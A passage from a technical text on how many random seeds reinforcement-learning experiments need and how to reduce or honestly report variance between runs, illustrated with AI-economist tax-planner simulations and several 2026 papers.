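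These calculations assume that results are roughly bell-shaped. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that a test's error rates become inaccurate when its assumptions don't hold. Results that split between two separate outcomes are far from bell-shaped. In the example with outcomes at 40 and 10, three seeds have a 1 in 4 chance of all reaching the same outcome. The interval would then be about 40 ± 5 or 10 ± 5, neither of which contains the true average of 25. With ten seeds, the chance of missing one of the outcomes falls to 1 in 512.

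Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. If three out of three runs succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 63 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If ten out of ten succeed, it could be as high as 26 per cent. The three matching runs of Curry and colleagues therefore do not rule out a second outcome in that economy.

### Comparing planners on the same seeds

A comparison can become more precise without any change in the spread if both planners train on the same seeds and the analysis uses the difference within each seed. With n seeds, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, and a correlation ρ between the two planners' results, the variance of the average difference is

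$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}$$

Suppose a new tax rule adds 1 to welfare in an economy whose runs end with welfare near 40 or near 10, and the seed determines which outcome a run reaches under either rule. If each rule is run with ten different seeds, the difference in average welfare has a standard error of about 6.8, which is too large to detect the improvement. If both rules are run with the same ten seeds, they reach the same outcome on each seed, so the gap between outcomes cancels and the standard error falls to 0.9.

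Sharma measured correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. When the government aimed for both high GDP and low inequality, basic income lowered the Gini index of wealth by 0.039. With shared seeds, the 95 per cent interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as if their seeds were unrelated widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. The wider interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 between seeds, more than twice the effect of the policy.

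Sharing seeds has no effect on the estimate when the correlation is zero, and makes it worse only when the correlation is negative. However, the evidence comes from one simulator and one added policy option. Two planners that learn by different algorithms use their random numbers differently, so their results on the same seed may have little in common. Sharing seeds also doesn't make training more dependable, since the runs that ended near 10 still do.

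### Starting from the same agents

Runs that start with the same pretrained agents also share the habits those agents have learned, such as who builds and who gathers. The AI Economist's first phase, in which agents learn without taxes, could provide these agents for every run of the second phase. This narrows the spread mainly by keeping runs near whatever division of labour the shared agents happened to develop, which may not be the best one.

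In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), all the driving agents start from one policy pretrained by imitation, and a penalty discourages them from moving far from it. To check whether separate runs had developed their own conventions, the researchers paired drivers from five seeds in all 25 combinations. Drivers from different runs remained compatible. The paper attributes this to the shared starting policy and the penalty. Runs that start from unrelated policies would test that explanation.

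Starting every run from the same checkpoint also means that the error bars leave out variation from earlier training. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains language-model agents to develop machine-learning systems, reports a score of 68.7 ± 0.6 per cent across three seeds, where 0.6 is the standard deviation. The paper states clearly that all three runs started from the same checkpoint and differed only in the order of tasks and the sampled actions. The result therefore shows only that the last stage of training is repeatable. Three runs are also too few to measure a standard deviation precisely. A measured value of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.3 to 3.8.

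Suppose final welfare has a standard deviation of 3 across pretrained populations, but only 1 across runs from the same population. Twenty runs from one population give a standard error of 0.22, but that population's average could easily be 3 away from the average over all populations. Five populations with four runs each give a standard error of 1.4, which includes the variation between populations. Twenty populations with one run each reduce it to 0.7.

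In Harvest and Clean Up, Gasztowtt and colleagues reset the agents to pretrained weights before every proposal. If all ten seeds used the same pretrained population, the reported errors leave out variation from pretraining. This would matter little for ranking planners with those particular agents, but more for predicting how a planner would do with other agents.

### Averaging late checkpoints

Near the end of training, a network's weights often keep moving around a good solution because each update contains noise. Averaging the weights from K late checkpoints cancels part of that movement. The variance would fall by a factor of K if the checkpoints were independent, but consecutive checkpoints are similar, so the reduction is smaller. Spacing the checkpoints further apart helps.

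In the one-worker example, a tax that varied around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points brought in 0.24 instead of 0.25. Averaging ten checkpoints would raise this to 0.249 if they were independent, or to about 0.2445 if they had a correlation of 0.5. None of the papers in the table of seed counts reports a test of checkpoint averaging, so the gain in a full tax economy is unknown.

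Averaging can also remove a regular cycle. In the audit example, where the planner and the worker keep responding to each other in an endless cycle, the averages over a full cycle are exactly the equilibrium values of ½ and ⅛. Averaging over only part of a cycle would give different values. Averaging a neural network's weights does not generally average its behaviour, so the averaged planner needs its own evaluation with agents that have adapted to it.

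All the checkpoints must come from one run, because two runs can learn the same behaviour with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging their weights may then produce different behaviour. Averaging the behaviour of runs that reached different outcomes can also fail. In the restaurant game, one run may end with both players at the planner's favourite, worth 2 to the planner, and another with both at the agent's favourite, worth 1. If each player independently chooses either restaurant half the time, they end up at different restaurants half the time, and the planner earns 0.75 on average, less than in either run.

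### Restarting failed runs

The simplest remedy for a collapsed run is to restart it with a new seed. If a share f of runs fails, one success takes 1/(1 − f) runs on average. In the example with outcomes at 40 and 10, restarting every run that ends near 10 doubles the computation and cuts the standard deviation from 15.1 to 2. The spread falls only because the failed runs are discarded, and the noise around the better outcome stays the same.

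*Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) reports a similar split for a single learner. On a large set of equations, the learner learned to solve all the main types with some seeds but got stuck on the easiest with others. With the best curriculum tested, six of eight runs avoided getting stuck. At that rate, a success would take 1.33 runs on average, but with only eight runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 93 per cent.

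Restarting training with new seeds becomes less practical as good outcomes become rarer, because it takes more runs to find one. If one run in ten reached the good outcome in an economy without exports, it would take 22 runs to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. Stopping runs that seem to have failed, such as those whose agents have hardly worked for the last 10 million steps, saves computation but may discard runs that are only slow to learn.

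A restart rule is a legitimate part of a training method if the researchers fix it in advance, apply it to every planner they compare, and include the discarded runs in the training compute they report. The results show the best outcome the method can find. They can't be used to predict what a tax policy would do in an economy that might also settle into the bad outcome, because the rule discards the runs that ended there.

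Some methods train a population of runs together and replace the weakest with copies of the strongest. The final runs then agree closely because they come from the same earlier run. Eight such runs are closer to one independent result than to eight, so measuring how much the method's results vary requires repeating the whole procedure.

### Several planners and several agent populations

A planner that trains with one population of agents learns rules that suit that population. If it trains with several at once, its gradient is averaged over their responses, which reduces the noise from any single population. This also changes the goal, because the planner is now trained to find rules that work across different outcomes.

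Suppose training can produce either of two populations, which supply 1 − t and (1 − t)³ units of labour, like the worker whose responsiveness alternated in the earlier test of fixed taxes. The table gives the revenue from each planner's tax:

| Planner trained with | Tax | Revenue, less responsive agents | Revenue, more responsive agents | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less responsive agents | 50% | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.156 |
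| More responsive agents | 25% | 0.188 | 0.105 | 0.146 |
| Both | 39% | 0.238 | 0.089 | 0.163 |

When each planner trains with only one population, the planners' tax rates differ by 25 percentage points, depending on which population the seed produced. Planners that train with both populations all choose the same tax rate. On average they do better than planners trained with one population, but they do worse than a planner trained only with the population that appears.

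Pairing every planner with every population, as the driving researchers did with their seeds, also shows whether disagreement between runs comes from the planners or the agents. It comes from the planners if results change with the planner but not with the population, and from the agents if the reverse is true. The test holds the agents' networks fixed, so measuring long-run welfare requires training the agents further under each planner's taxes.

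The other option is to freeze each finished planner and train entirely new agents under it. This gives a better estimate of how good each planner is, though it does not make planners from different seeds more alike. Suppose differences between planners produce a standard deviation of 1 in welfare, and luck in the agents' training independently produces a standard deviation of 3. If a researcher picks the best of ten runs by final welfare, that run will look about 4.9 better than average, but its planner will be only about 0.5 better. Nearly all of the apparent advantage came from the agents that trained alongside it.

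Averaging each planner's score over four new populations halves the standard deviation due to luck from 3 to 1.5. The planner with the highest average score will be about 0.85 better than the average planner. Its score will still be too high because it was selected as the highest of ten, so the final estimate should come from another new set of agents.

### Smaller error bars without steadier training

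Some practices make results look more consistent without changing how training behaves. Dropping failed seeds turns the mixed result of 25 ± 15 into 40 ± 2, which is accurate for the successful runs but misleading as a description of the method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* criticises the related habit of reporting only the best few runs. The equation-solving study reports separate averages for all seeds and for the successful ones, along with the number of seeds in each group.

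Gasztowtt and colleagues include planners that did not converge in their payoff table, using each planner's payoff at the end of training, but leave those runs out of their plots of individual convergence times. A method's average convergence time can therefore look shorter if its slowest runs never converge.

Smoothing makes each run's curve easier to read but doesn't narrow the spread between runs. If welfare varies from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 6, a moving average over 100 independent episodes reduces that to 0.6, but a run that ends near 40 and one that ends near 10 are still about 30 apart.

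Choosing when to measure each run can skew results just as choosing seeds can. Reporting each run's best checkpoint counts lucky peaks as progress and hides later drops. *Territory Paint Wars* measures every seed at the same episode to prevent this, and *MLToolBench* evaluates every run at its final checkpoint. A fixed evaluation point matters even more for a planner whose reward can peak just before the agents adapt to its taxes.
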